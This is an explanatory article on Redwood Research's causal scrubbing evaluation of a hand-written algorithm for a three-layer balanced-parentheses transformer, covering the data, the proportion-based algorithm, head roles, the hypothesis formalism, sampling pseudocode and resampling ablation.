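# Testing a hand-written algorithm for a balanced-parentheses transformer with causal scrubbing

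## The parenthesis classifier and its data

In December 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, published a test of its own explanation of how a small neural network classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Its researchers had written the explanation as an algorithm that a person could follow by hand, and they tested it with causal scrubbing. In this procedure, researchers replace a network's internal values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that doing so should be harmless, then measure how much worse the network performs. The broad outline of the explanation held up fairly well, and the full detail less well. How good the scores are is still disputed.

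A string of parentheses is balanced if every open parenthesis is closed by a later close parenthesis, and every close parenthesis closes an earlier open one. For example, `(())` and `()(()())` are balanced. The string `()())()` is unbalanced because its fifth character closes nothing. The string `)(()` has two parentheses of each kind, but it is also unbalanced because its first character closes nothing and its second is never closed.

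### Where the project came from

The work is in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network into a computation people can understand. Eight people at Redwood wrote it up, including Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Buck Shlegeris. Tao Lin wrote the software.

Before using causal scrubbing, Redwood Research had already analysed the classifier in unpublished work. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing*, the main write-up of the method, calls this earlier approach "ad-hoc interpretability". The analysis produced a qualitative explanation of which part of the network does which job and how the parts combine. Unlike many such explanations, it made predictions that could turn out false, but there was no agreed way to find out how much of it was true.

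In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier full draft of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues make the general complaint that interpretability researchers invented their checks case by case. One team, studying where the language model GPT-2 stores facts, overwrote some internal values and observed that the model then behaved as though an edited fact were true. Another team offered six lines of evidence for its claim about a single type of component. Either might be persuasive, but to decide whether to believe the result, a reader has to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth, and then rely on "researcher judgment". Chan and colleagues wanted something closer to property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that a program should have and a tool checks it automatically on many generated inputs.

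The Redwood researchers had a more specific worry about ablation, the most common check, which disables a component to see whether performance drops. Ablation works well for showing that a component matters but much less well for showing what information it carries, and Redwood's account of the parenthesis classifier consists largely of claims about that information.

The work also had a practical motive. In October 2022 Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, invited applications for a programme in which 30 to 50 people would work in parallel on explaining model behaviours. They wrote that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had until then been a big bottleneck, because they expected the output of so many people to be unreliable. They planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious results that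 participants submitted for internal review, and they scheduled a replication of some of the parenthesis results for the fourth day of training. They also wrote that causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but cannot confirm one, a limit that applies to every score the method produces.

Redwood used a small model because it wanted to work on finding explanations and validating them, as separate problems, without the extra difficulties of a large language model. When a simple algorithm can solve the task, the researchers can at least say clearly what they think the network computes. If that explanation scores badly, they have a precise claim to revise.

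The drawback of the parenthesis classifier is that it is an easy case, since its task has a well-known short solution. In the REMIX announcement, Shlegeris gave the name "streetlight interpretability" to research on behaviours chosen because they look easy to interpret, after the man who searches for his keys only where the light is good. Shlegeris was writing about language models, and suspected that they mostly run on huge piles of correlations and heuristics that no short algorithm describes. The term fits the parenthesis classifier even better. A good score here would therefore be weak evidence about whether similar explanations exist for large models. A poor score would be more informative, because it would show that an explanation can look right to the people who found it and still be substantially incomplete in about the most favourable setting available.

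### The parts of a transformer

The classifier is a transformer, the type of network also used in modern language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, the symbols of its vocabulary. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. This vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position.

Each layer of the network then takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any point in the network, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Because it is a sum, researchers can split it into terms and study what each term contributes, or replace one term and leave the others alone. Most of the experiments on the classifier depend on this.

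Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position i, the query position, the head computes a set of weights A_ij over the positions j that it can draw from, the key positions. The weights are never negative and they sum to one. The head's output at position i is then

output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij v_j

where v_j is a vector that the head computes from the residual stream at position j, and W_O is a fixed matrix learned in training. In words, the head takes a weighted average over positions and adds a transformed version of that average to the residual stream at position i. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and as Elhage and colleagues show, one can treat them as fully independent, each adding its own term to the sum.

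The other kind of component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Its non-linearity lets it turn a smoothly varying quantity, such as a proportion, into something close to a yes-or-no answer.

The network applies layer norm before each component takes its input from the residual stream. Layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It is used mostly to make training easier, but it also means that the components' effects on the verdict don't simply add up. The division scales a head's contribution relative to everything else at that position, so its effect depends somewhat on what the other components have added.

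Log loss measures the classifier's performance. The classifier outputs a probability that the string is balanced. If it gives probability q to the correct label, its loss on that string is −ln q, in units called nats. A probability of 90% gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, while a probability of 1% gives about 4.6 nats. The loss is zero when the classifier is certain of the right answer, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. A few confident mistakes can therefore raise the average loss over a dataset more than many uncertain answers do.

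### The model

Redwood's classifier has three layers, each with two attention heads followed by an MLP. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

The vocabulary has five tokens: the open parenthesis, the close parenthesis, and special tokens for the beginning, the end and padding. The BEGIN token is always at position 0. Up to 40 parentheses follow, then the END token, then padding up to a total length of 42. For example, the string `(())` has its parentheses at positions 1 to 4, the END token at position 5, and padding at positions 6 to 41. A mask stops the attention heads from giving any weight to padding.

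After the third layer, a final layer norm and a linear layer compute the classification from the residual stream at position 0 alone. The token there is the same for every string, and MLPs and layer norms act on each position separately, so information about the parentheses can reach position 0 only through attention heads. The network has six heads, which leaves few routes to investigate.

This arrangement works only because attention in Redwood's classifier runs in both directions, so every position can draw on every parenthesis in the string. A language model such as GPT-2 instead has a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and the positions before it so that the model cannot look ahead at the word it has to predict. With such a mask, position 0 could draw only on itself, and the classifier would give the same verdict for every string.

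### The data

Redwood trained the network on 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% were random strings with an even number of parentheses. The rest were special cases (the empty string and strings of odd length) and adversarial strings, which other models had misclassified.

If each character were chosen by a fair coin flip, only about 4% of strings of length 10 would be balanced, and about 0.6% of strings of length 40. A network trained on such data could do very well by always answering "unbalanced". Redwood therefore raised the share of balanced strings to about 26%. Always answering "unbalanced" is still right about 74% of the time on this data, so the classifier's accuracy should be compared with that baseline.

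The write-up contradicts itself about the share of balanced strings in the training set. The same appendix that gives the 26% also describes the set as "class-balanced", which would normally mean that half the strings are balanced. Even if 26% of the random strings and all of the special cases and adversarial strings were balanced, the share in the whole set would be only about 32%. Perhaps the training procedure gave the two classes equal weight, but that is a guess.

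The 26% figure looks right for the data used in the experiments. When Redwood shuffled the model's outputs among the strings, 61% of the outputs were still correct. This is almost exactly what a 26% share would give, because two randomly chosen strings would have the same label with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or about 0.615. An even split would have given 50%.

All the experiments use only the random strings. The network is close to perfect on these, with an accuracy of 99.99% and an average loss of 0.0003, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 99.97%. Chan and colleagues say they left out the rest "mostly to make our lives easier". They also have a better reason, which is that a behaviour is easier to explain when the model actually has it, and this model struggles on the adversarial strings. An explanation of its performance on the full training set would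 also have to account for its failures, and would be much harder to produce.

Because of this restriction, the experiments test only an explanation of how the network achieves low loss on random strings. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour on harder strings may need a subtly different explanation. The network was also trained on the adversarial strings and the special cases, and it may have learned mechanisms for them that are rarely used on random strings. These mechanisms would still be present during the experiments and could make the results less clear. Chan and colleagues wrote that it would have been cleaner to train the model on random strings alone, and that they would do so if they repeated the investigation.

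## The algorithm the model was thought to run

To check a string of parentheses by hand, it is enough to keep a running count. Start at the right-hand end with the count at zero and move left, adding one at each close parenthesis and subtracting one at each open one. This count is the nesting depth, and Chan and colleagues compare its rise and fall to an elevation profile. The string is balanced if it passes two tests:

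- The equal-count test asks whether the depth is back at zero after the leftmost parenthesis. This happens exactly when the string has as many open as close parentheses.
- The horizon test asks whether the depth stays at zero or above at every position.

As long as the depth has not gone negative, it is the number of close parentheses not yet matched with an open parenthesis to their left. Each open parenthesis matches one of them. If the depth drops below zero, some open parenthesis has no unmatched close parenthesis to its right. If the depth never goes negative but finishes above zero, some close parentheses remain unmatched. A string that avoids both problems is balanced.

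Scanning from left to right would work just as well. Chan and colleagues think the network works from the right, probably because the classifier uses the output at position 0. A scan from the right leaves the count for the whole string at position 1, however long the string is, while a scan from the left would leave it at the last parenthesis, whose position varies.

The scan direction changes which tests an unbalanced string fails. Scanning `()))` from the right gives depths of 1, 2, 3, 2, so the string passes the horizon test and fails only the equal-count test. Scanning from the left and adding one at each open parenthesis gives 1, 0, −1, −2, so the string fails both. Both scans classify the string as unbalanced, but the experiments sort strings by the tests they fail, and they always use the scan from the right.

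Chan and colleagues call this a natural algorithm and note that the language models Codex and GPT-3 produce something similar when asked to balance parentheses. This makes it a sensible first guess, but it is little evidence of what a small transformer does internally. The version Chan and colleagues attribute to the network differs from the textbook version in two ways.

### Proportions in place of a count

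An attention head moves averages between positions, so it has no direct way to keep a running count, which would need a total. Chan and colleagues therefore describe the network as tracking a proportion. For a string of n parentheses, they define the open proportion p_i as the share of parentheses from position i to the end of the string that are open:

p_i = (number of open parentheses at positions i to n) / (n − i + 1)

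If d_i is the nesting depth at position i, a little algebra gives

p_i = 1/2 − d_i / (2(n − i + 1))

A depth of zero therefore corresponds to a proportion of 0.5. Positive depths give proportions below 0.5, and negative depths give proportions above it. The equal-count test becomes p_1 = 0.5, and the horizon test becomes p_i ≤ 0.5 at every position i.

Chan and colleagues say that the proportion contains the same information as the depth. This is true for the two tests, which depend only on whether the depth is negative, zero or positive. Recovering the depth itself also requires the number of parentheses counted. A proportion of 1/3 could mean a depth of 1 over three parentheses or 10 over thirty.

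The write-up correctly gives the horizon test as p_i ≤ 0.5, but then adds that a string fails if the proportion is "less than 0.5 at any point". It should be more than 0.5. As printed, the condition would fail every non-empty balanced string, because each ends in a close parenthesis, where the proportion is 0.

The main drawback of using a proportion is that a single error changes it less in a longer string. Changing one close parenthesis to an open one in a balanced string of length 4 moves p_1 from 0.5 to 0.75. In a string of length 40, the same change moves it to 0.525. Whatever part of the network applies the test therefore has to distinguish values that are closer together as strings get longer.

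*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a similar mechanism in a language model. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, so that the remaining connections would be easier to trace. In one task, the model had to choose between closing a list with one square bracket and closing a nested list with two. They found an attention head that averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text, and a later head that applies a threshold to the result.

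The averaging caused the model to make predictable errors. The signal fades as a list gets longer, so the model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues could also cause the opposite error, closing a flat list with two brackets, by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment earlier in the code.

If Redwood's account is right, this should affect the parenthesis classifier less. Close parentheses move its average in the opposite direction from open ones, so the dividing line stays at 0.5 for strings of any length, and only the margin around it shrinks as strings get longer. Still, the OpenAI result makes the general idea more credible, because it shows that another transformer, trained on a different task, also represents nesting with an average.

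### The check on the first parenthesis

The other change is an extra condition. Chan and colleagues believe that the network separately checks whether the string starts with an open parenthesis, and that it does this in the same circuit as the equal-count test. They combine the two into a single test, which they write as count( and which is called the start-open count test here. A string passes if its first parenthesis is open and p_1 is exactly 0.5. The full algorithm is then

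balanced = (first parenthesis is open) AND (p_1 = 0.5) AND (p_i ≤ 0.5 for every i)

Passing any one of these conditions means only that the string might be balanced. Failing one is enough to settle that it isn't.

Four short strings show what each test catches. Each cell gives the nesting depth followed by the open proportion. The scan runs from right to left, so each row reads from position 4 back to position 1.

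| String | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Start-open count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0; 1/2 | 1; 1/3 | 2; 0 | 1; 0 | pass | pass |
| `())(` | 0; 1/2 | 1; 1/3 | 0; 1/2 | −1; 1 | pass | fail |
| `()))` | 2; 1/4 | 3; 0 | 2; 0 | 1; 0 | fail | pass |
| `)(()` | 0; 1/2 | −1; 2/3 | 0; 1/2 | 1; 0 | fail | fail |

The string `(())` reaches a depth of 2 and returns to zero, so it passes every test. The string `())(` also ends at zero and starts with an open parenthesis, but its last open parenthesis is never closed. The depth there is −1 and the proportion is 1, so only the horizon test rejects the string. The depth of `()))` never goes negative, but two close parentheses are left over at the end, so only the count test rejects it.

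The last string, `)(()`, has two parentheses of each kind, so it would pass the plain equal-count test. It fails the start-open count test because its first parenthesis is closed. It also fails the horizon test, at position 2, and this is no coincidence. Take any string of n parentheses with equal counts and a closed start. All n/2 of its open parentheses must lie among the n − 1 positions from 2 onwards, so

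p_2 = (n/2) / (n − 1) > 1/2

The horizon test therefore rejects every such string on its own. The check on the first parenthesis is redundant in the ideal algorithm, and Chan and colleagues include it only because they think the network performs it.

Training may have produced the redundant check because it is more precise. For a string of length 40 with equal counts and a closed start, p_2 is 20/39, or about 0.513, which is easy to confuse with 0.5. The model can read the first parenthesis directly from the embedding at position 1, without averaging. This is a guess, but it illustrates why an explanation of a trained network can't simply be the shortest correct program for the task. If a component responds to a closed start, an explanation that leaves this out is wrong about the component, even if it classifies every string correctly.

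The two main tests overlap in a similar way. A string with more open than close parentheses has p_1 above 0.5, so it already fails the horizon test at position 1. The count test is needed only to reject strings like `()))`, where every open parenthesis has a partner but some close parentheses do not.

### Which part does what

Redwood's earlier work on the network had suggested how its components share out these steps. The account runs as follows:

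1. Head 0.0 computes p_i at every position i. It spreads its attention roughly evenly over position i and the positions after it, and writes in opposite directions for open and close parentheses.
2. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn these proportions into pass-or-fail results. At position 1 they compute the start-open count test, and at every position they compute the horizon test for that position.
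3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the start-open count test from position 1 to position 0.
4. Head 2.1 checks that the horizon test passed at every position and writes the answer to position 0, where the classifier picks it up.

This arrangement fits the architecture: attention heads do the averaging and the copying between positions, and MLPs do the thresholding.

Attention comes before the MLP within each layer, so head 1.0 can use the output of only the layer 0 MLP, while head 2.0 can also use the output of the layer 1 MLP. If both heads carry the result of the start-open count test, at least a rough version of that result must exist after the layer 0 MLP.

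In Redwood's account, head 2.1 has to signal a failure of the horizon test at any one of up to 40 positions. If it averaged evenly over all of them, a single failure could easily be lost. Redwood proposed that the head attends mostly to positions where the test has failed, and that attending to them makes it write in the "unbalanced" direction, so a single failure can dominate the output.

The account includes no role for heads 0.1 and 1.1 or the MLP in layer 2, and this omission is also a claim that could be false.

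### The attribution plot

If the account is right, the outputs of heads 2.0 and 2.1 alone should be enough to tell which tests a string fails. Head 2.0 should favour "balanced" when the string passes the start-open count test and "unbalanced" when it fails, and head 2.1 should do the same for the horizon test. Before turning to causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues looked for this pattern by estimating each head's direct effect on the verdict.

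Because the final layer norm makes a head's effect depend on the other components, Chan and colleagues averaged over many possible backgrounds. To score head 2.0 on a string, they took the head's output at position 0, which they call x_2.0, and added it to everything else in the residual stream at position 0 as computed on a randomly chosen string, which they call y′. They put the sum through the final layer norm and linear layer, together written as f, and averaged the result over the random strings:

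attribution of head 2.0 = E_y′ [ f(x_2.0 + y′) ]

They scored head 2.1 in the same way. Other methods, such as treating the layer norm as linear, gave similar results. Because f contains only the last two steps of the network, the score leaves out anything that the MLP in layer 2 does with a head's output.

They describe the score slightly inconsistently. They say f gives the log-probability that the string is balanced, but a log-probability can't be positive, and the plot has positive values on both axes. They probably plotted logits (the logarithm of the odds), since elsewhere they describe the scores as a predicted influence on the logits.

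The plot has one point for each string, with head 2.0's score on the horizontal axis and head 2.1's score on the vertical axis. If each head performed its own test perfectly and independently, the points would form four clusters, one in each corner. Two of the four groups of strings were in their expected corners.

| Tests the string fails | Expected from head 2.0 | Expected from head 2.1 | Result |
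|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | balanced | balanced | as expected |
| Start-open count only | unbalanced | balanced | as expected |
| Horizon only | balanced | unbalanced | head 2.0 favours "unbalanced" for about half |
| Both | unbalanced | unbalanced | head 2.1 favours "balanced" for some |

The strings that fail only the horizon test are harder for the account to explain. They all start with an open parenthesis and have equal counts, so a head that carried only the start-open count result would treat them exactly like balanced strings. Head 2.0 pushes about half of them towards "unbalanced", so it must be receiving some other information. A possible source is head 1.1, which has no role in the account. The researchers had some initial evidence that it detects certain horizon failures and writes this information to position 1, where head 2.0 would read it.

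The errors on strings that fail both tests show that head 2.1 isn't an exact horizon test either. Chan and colleagues later traced some of its errors to head 0.0, which also gives some attention to positions before i and so computes something slightly different from p_i.

If each character were chosen by a fair coin flip, about 82% of the unbalanced strings of length 40 would fail both tests, 12% would fail only the start-open count test, and 6% would fail only the horizon test. The group on which head 2.0 behaves most strangely is therefore probably small.

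The group that fails both tests is probably by far the largest. If head 2.1 is wrong on one of these strings, head 2.0 can still mark it as unbalanced, so the network still classifies it correctly and the loss hardly changes. Training on random strings would therefore have put little pressure on head 2.1 to get these cases right.

The same overlap makes the explanation harder to check. When most unbalanced strings fail both tests, a head that tracks a mixture of the two will look much like a head that tracks only one. The plot shows that the heads don't split the tests cleanly, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's performance can be explained by assuming that they do.

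## Turning the algorithm into a testable hypothesis

To measure how much of the classifier's performance their algorithm explains, Redwood's researchers needed to state it in a form a program could check. A sentence such as "head 2.0 carries the result of the start-open count test" doesn't specify what to change inside the network or what should happen afterwards. Causal scrubbing requires a hypothesis in a fixed format, from which a program can work out which changes to make.

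### The three parts of a hypothesis

The method starts with a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for each item in it. For the classifier, an item is a string with its correct label, and f is the log loss on that string. The thing to explain is the average of f over D. Redwood Research defines a hypothesis about this average as a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a graph of the model's computation. Each node is a step, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second uses the first's output. G must give exactly the same result as f on every input.
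- I is a graph of the proposed interpretation. Its nodes compute simple features of the input, such as whether a string passes the equal-count test.
- c is a map from the nodes of I to the nodes of G. It pairs each feature with the part of the model that supposedly represents it.

The map c has to send different nodes of I to different nodes of G, and for every edge from u to v in I, G must have an edge from c(u) to c(v). A hypothesis therefore can't route a feature between two parts of the model that have no connection. Each graph has a single input node and a single output node, and c maps the input node of I to that of G and the output node of I to that of G. Any part of G that c leaves out is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

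Chan and colleagues point out that c only pairs nodes and doesn't specify how to translate "passes the equal-count test" into a vector. They also note that the interpretation I may sometimes give the wrong answer, in which case the hypothesis implies that the model should make the same mistakes. This doesn't arise for the parenthesis classifier, because the hand-written algorithm is always right.

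### Rewriting the model

Redwood Research allows G to be any rewrite of the original code that leaves the output unchanged on every input, so researchers can give each claim its own node.

Experiment 1a, the simplest test of the classifier's heads, is an example. Just before the final layer norm, the residual stream at position 0 is the sum of ten terms: the embedding, the outputs of six heads and the outputs of three MLPs. The hypothesis keeps heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 as separate nodes and adds the other seven terms together in one node. G has only five computations, which are these four nodes and the final step that turns the sum into a verdict. Each computation can be large, though; the node for head 2.0 covers everything needed to compute that head's output from the string, including earlier layers.

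The interpretation in 1a assigns the equal-count test to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the horizon test to head 2.1, then combines the results with an AND. Since c can't send one node to two heads, I contains two copies of the equal-count node. Redwood could instead have merged the two heads into a single node of G. That would be a slightly different hypothesis, because the merged heads would always receive the same string instead of possibly different ones.

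Another useful rewrite splits an activation into a prediction and an error. If φ(x) is a researcher's formula for what a component should output on string x, then

activation = φ(x) + (activation − φ(x))

This is true for any φ. The hypothesis adds the claim that only the first term carries important information, so swapping the error term between strings should not raise the loss. If the formula is poor, the error term will contain information that the model uses, and swapping it will raise the loss. Redwood used this rewrite to test a formula for head 0.0's output in terms of the open proportion. To test a claim that a feature lies along particular directions of an activation, the researcher similarly splits the activation into its component along those directions and the remainder.

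Some legitimate rewrites explain nothing, such as replacing the model with a giant lookup table or, if the model were perfect, replacing its loss with the constant zero. Causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful to the model, and it won't show whether the interpretation is useful. Chan and colleagues considered this freedom to rewrite the model to be one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. Two researchers can rewrite the same model in incompatible ways, and Redwood had no general method for combining their hypotheses.

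### Unfolding the model into a tree

In an ordinary network, a component sends the same output to everything that uses it. Head 1.0 adds its output to the residual stream, which feeds the final layer norm, the layer 2 heads and the MLPs in layers 1 and 2. Experiment 1a tests a claim about only the direct connection from head 1.0 to the final layer norm, so changing the head's output everywhere would test a different claim.

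Redwood therefore unfolds G into a tree, a step it calls treeifying. Each path from input to output gets its own copy of the input and of the components along the path. Copies of head 1.0 then appear on its own direct branch, inside the branch for head 2.0, and inside the branch for the remaining terms. If every copy of the input holds the same string, the tree gives the same output as the original model. If the copies hold different strings, each branch computes its result from its own string until it joins another branch.

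*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes three levels of precision for replacing a node's output. Researchers can replace the whole output, which affects every later component. They can replace it along a single edge, so that only one later component receives the new value. Or they can replace it along an entire path, which requires the tree, is the most precise and takes the most computation.

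### The sampling algorithm

A hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. If a node matters because of a feature, its activation can come from any string with the same value of that feature, and if the node doesn't matter, its activation can come from any string. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted kinds of swap at once, using randomly chosen strings. In the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's inventors later defended the complexity of this approach, arguing that scoring a whole explanation with a single number seems to require making every intervention together.

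In the pseudocode below, the parents of a node are the nodes that feed directly into it.

```
estimate(hypothesis):
    repeat many times:
        ref = a random item from the dataset
        record scrub(output node of I, ref)
    return the average of the recorded losses

scrub(node, ref):
    if node is the input node:
        return ref
    other = a random item from the dataset
    for each parent P of c(node) in G:
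        if node has a parent Q in I with c(Q) = P:
            new = a random item that agrees with ref on feature Q
            value[P] = scrub(Q, new)
        else:
            value[P] = the value of P when the model runs on other
    return the output of c(node), computed from these values
```

The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each important node, it draws an item that agrees with the current reference on the relevant feature, and this item becomes the reference for everything further back. All the unimportant parents of a node share one random item. At the input node, the only item that agrees with the reference is the reference itself, so the model runs on a real string.

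Anyone implementing the method should use the published pseudocode, because the pseudocode in Chan and colleagues' draft checks agreement on the node being computed instead of on the parent that feeds into it. The draft's prose explanation describes the check correctly.

The repeated sampling doesn't distort the mix of strings. Suppose a feature sorts the dataset into classes, and the algorithm draws a reference and then a new string from the same class. The probability of getting a particular string x is

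P(new = x) = Σ_k P(ref is in class k) · P(x | class k) = P(x)

Each part of the model therefore receives strings with the same frequencies as in the original data, however many draws came before, and only the combination of strings across parts is unusual.

Redwood Research also proved the stronger result that, in these combinations, the features feeding into each node of I occur together exactly as often as they do in ordinary data. The strings are otherwise as random as possible, meaning that their joint distribution has the maximum entropy under that constraint. In experiment 1a, for example, heads 1.0 and 2.0 never receive strings that disagree on the equal-count test, since no real string could both pass and fail it. Apart from the features named in the hypothesis, anything their strings have in common is due to chance.

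### One run of experiment 1a

Suppose the reference input is `(())`. It is balanced, so it passes both the equal-count test and the horizon test. The algorithm might then draw these strings:

| Part of the model | What the string must do | Example draw |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | pass the equal-count test | `())(` |
| Head 2.0 | pass the equal-count test | `)(()` |
| Head 2.1 | pass the horizon test | `()))` |
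| The other seven terms | anything | `((((` |

The researcher runs the model on each of the four strings and keeps only the relevant part of each run, at position 0. Writing h for a head's output and x for the string drawn for it, the new residual stream is

r = h_1.0(x_1.0) + h_2.0(x_2.0) + h_2.1(x_2.1) + rest(x_rand)

The final layer norm and linear layer turn r into a probability q that the string is balanced. The loss for this run is −ln q, because the label comes from the reference input, which is balanced.

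All four strings in the table are unbalanced, and the intact model would almost certainly classify each one as "unbalanced". But the hypothesis implies that their parts should combine to give "balanced", because heads 1.0 and 2.0 should detect only that the counts are equal, and head 2.1 should detect only that the depth never goes negative. If the heads respond to any flaw in their strings, q will fall and the loss will rise.

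The reference input supplies only a label and the values of the claimed features. The model does not run on it, because head 2.0's output on `(())` would help the model towards the right answer whatever feature the head was using, so the test could not show which one it was. A random draw can still select the reference, but this will usually be rare with 100,000 strings to choose from.

The string `)(()` has equal numbers of open and close parentheses but starts with a close parenthesis. Redwood's earlier work suggested that head 2.0 detects when a string starts this way. Experiment 1a ignores the first parenthesis in the draw for head 2.0 and still recovers 88% of the loss, but a later experiment shows that including it helps.

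The draws differ when the reference is unbalanced, as with `()))`, which fails the equal-count test and passes the horizon test. The strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 must then both have unequal counts, so one could be `((((` and the other `))))`. The hypothesis treats these as equivalent even though one has only open parentheses and the other only close ones, which is a stronger claim than the phrase "computes the equal-count test" might suggest.

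Redwood's description of 1a skips a step in the full recursion, which would first draw another string with the same label as the reference and then require the strings for the heads to agree with that one. Skipping it doesn't change the expected loss, because a random unbalanced string is just as likely to fail a given combination of tests whether it is the original reference or a second draw, and only the reference's label enters the loss.

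### What the swaps can test

The feature in a hypothesis affects the experiment only by sorting strings into groups. Two features that sort the strings in the same way allow the same swaps and so give the same expected score. Experiment 1a therefore can't show whether the network represents equal counts as a nesting depth of zero or as an open proportion of 0.5, because the same strings satisfy both conditions. It also can't show whether a large activation stands for a pass or a fail.

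Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than the intuitive claim that an activation represents a feature. They consider it strong enough for a meaningful test, but not to rule out every wrong hypothesis. To test how the network encodes a feature, a researcher has to include the encoding in the graph, for instance by splitting an activation into φ(x) and an error term.

Adding intermediate steps also makes the test more demanding. A comment on the post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that sorts lists. If the interpretation splits quicksort into several nodes but the model uses merge sort, the swaps at those nodes should damage the model's performance. With only one node labelled "sorted list", the test would not distinguish the two algorithms.

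Causal scrubbing also makes only swaps that should not change the result if the hypothesis is correct. Causal abstraction, a related approach, can change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Partly for reasons like this, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal approaches and full causal abstraction as the strictest. In the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing*, a reader suggested adding swaps that should change the model's behaviour. The reply was favourable but cautioned that such swaps could push the model into unfamiliar states, so that even a correct hypothesis might fail.

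Causal scrubbing is still much stricter than an ordinary check on a circuit, the subset of a network that researchers think performs a task. An ordinary check usually replaces everything outside the circuit and leaves the circuit intact. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) emphasises that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit receive values from random inputs, and those inside it receive values from inputs that agree on the relevant feature.

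### Why Redwood used resampling

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with one from another input. The older alternatives are zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research considers a component unimportant if the model doesn't use what the component's outputs indicate about the particular input, even if the model depends on those outputs having their usual size and spread. It therefore preferred resampling, which keeps the usual spread of values and removes only their connection to the input.

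One of Redwood Research's three more specific objections to zero and mean ablation is that they can produce activations the model never encounters. If a head's outputs form two clusters, one for "pass" and one for "fail", the average lies between them, and the later layers haven't been trained to handle it.

Ablations can also change performance for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives higher answers when a useless component is held at its mean. Mean ablation would then increase the error on data where the model's predictions are already too high, making the component look important, but reduce the error on data where they are too low.

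The remaining objection is that a constant value removes variation that the model may depend on. Redwood imagines a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training. The model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the model use M3, so performance barely changes and M2 appears not to matter. Random outputs from M2 would not trigger this switch, so the model would do worse, revealing M2's role. Redwood concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

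These are good reasons not to use zero ablation by default, but resampling has a similar problem. Each activation is normal on its own, but the sum in the residual stream may combine outputs that would never occur together. Resampling can also raise the loss more than removing a signal would, because a resampled head can contribute strong evidence about the wrong string, while a head held at its mean contributes nothing specific to the verdict. Log loss penalizes confident wrong answers heavily.

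In later work, Miller and colleagues regard both resampling and mean ablation as more principled than zero ablation, because they remove what varies across the data and keep what is constant. They also found that scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to details of the ablation that had seemed insignificant, and concluded that such scores partly measure the researchers' choices.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a clear example of how the choice of ablation can affect a conclusion. In every model tested, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage under resampling on the band of inputs used to find them. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation and vanished under zero ablation. The mean-ablation comparison is hard to interpret for the larger models because the shared core of their circuits had almost no accuracy left. Even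 so, a researcher who used only resampling could easily have concluded that the circuits were specialised.

Resampling has become a common alternative to mean ablation, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) attributes the change to causal scrubbing. But resampling hasn't replaced mean ablation. Gao and colleagues, whose bracket-counting model works somewhat like Redwood's classifier, repeated Redwood's three objections to mean ablation and used it anyway. They had found that even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy, and judged the loss of faithfulness "not so bad".

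### Drawing unimportant inputs together or apart

Deciding which parts of a model are unimportant doesn't settle how to replace them. In experiment 1a, the seven terms outside the hypothesis could all come from one random string, or each could come from its own. Using separate strings permits more swaps, so it amounts to a stronger claim, that neither the individual terms nor the correlations between them matter.

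By default, Redwood Research picks a different random string for each node and uses it for all of that node's unimportant inputs. It gives two reasons for not using a separate string for each unimportant input. First, the result would depend on arbitrary decisions about how to draw the graph, because an attention layer can be one node or one node per head. Second, the researchers thought that a model's inputs should stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of their normal correlations intact, though they weren't sure which correlations mattered.

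A researcher can remove the ambiguity by explicitly including the unimportant parts in the hypothesis. Each group of parts that should share a string becomes a single node of G, and I gets a matching node whose feature has the same value for every input, so causal scrubbing can draw any string for that group. Whether the parts shared a string made little difference in most of the classifier experiments. It mattered when Redwood split head 2.1's input into separate terms, because drawing a different string for each term made a hypothesis look more accurate than it was.

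### Specificity, accuracy and cost

A hypothesis that specifies almost nothing can get a perfect score. If it claims only that the whole model uses the whole string, the only permitted swap is to replace a string with itself, and the loss doesn't change. Similarly, if a feature is so narrow that no two strings in the dataset share a value, each string can only be replaced with itself. The score is therefore informative only when considered alongside how much of the computation the hypothesis specifies.

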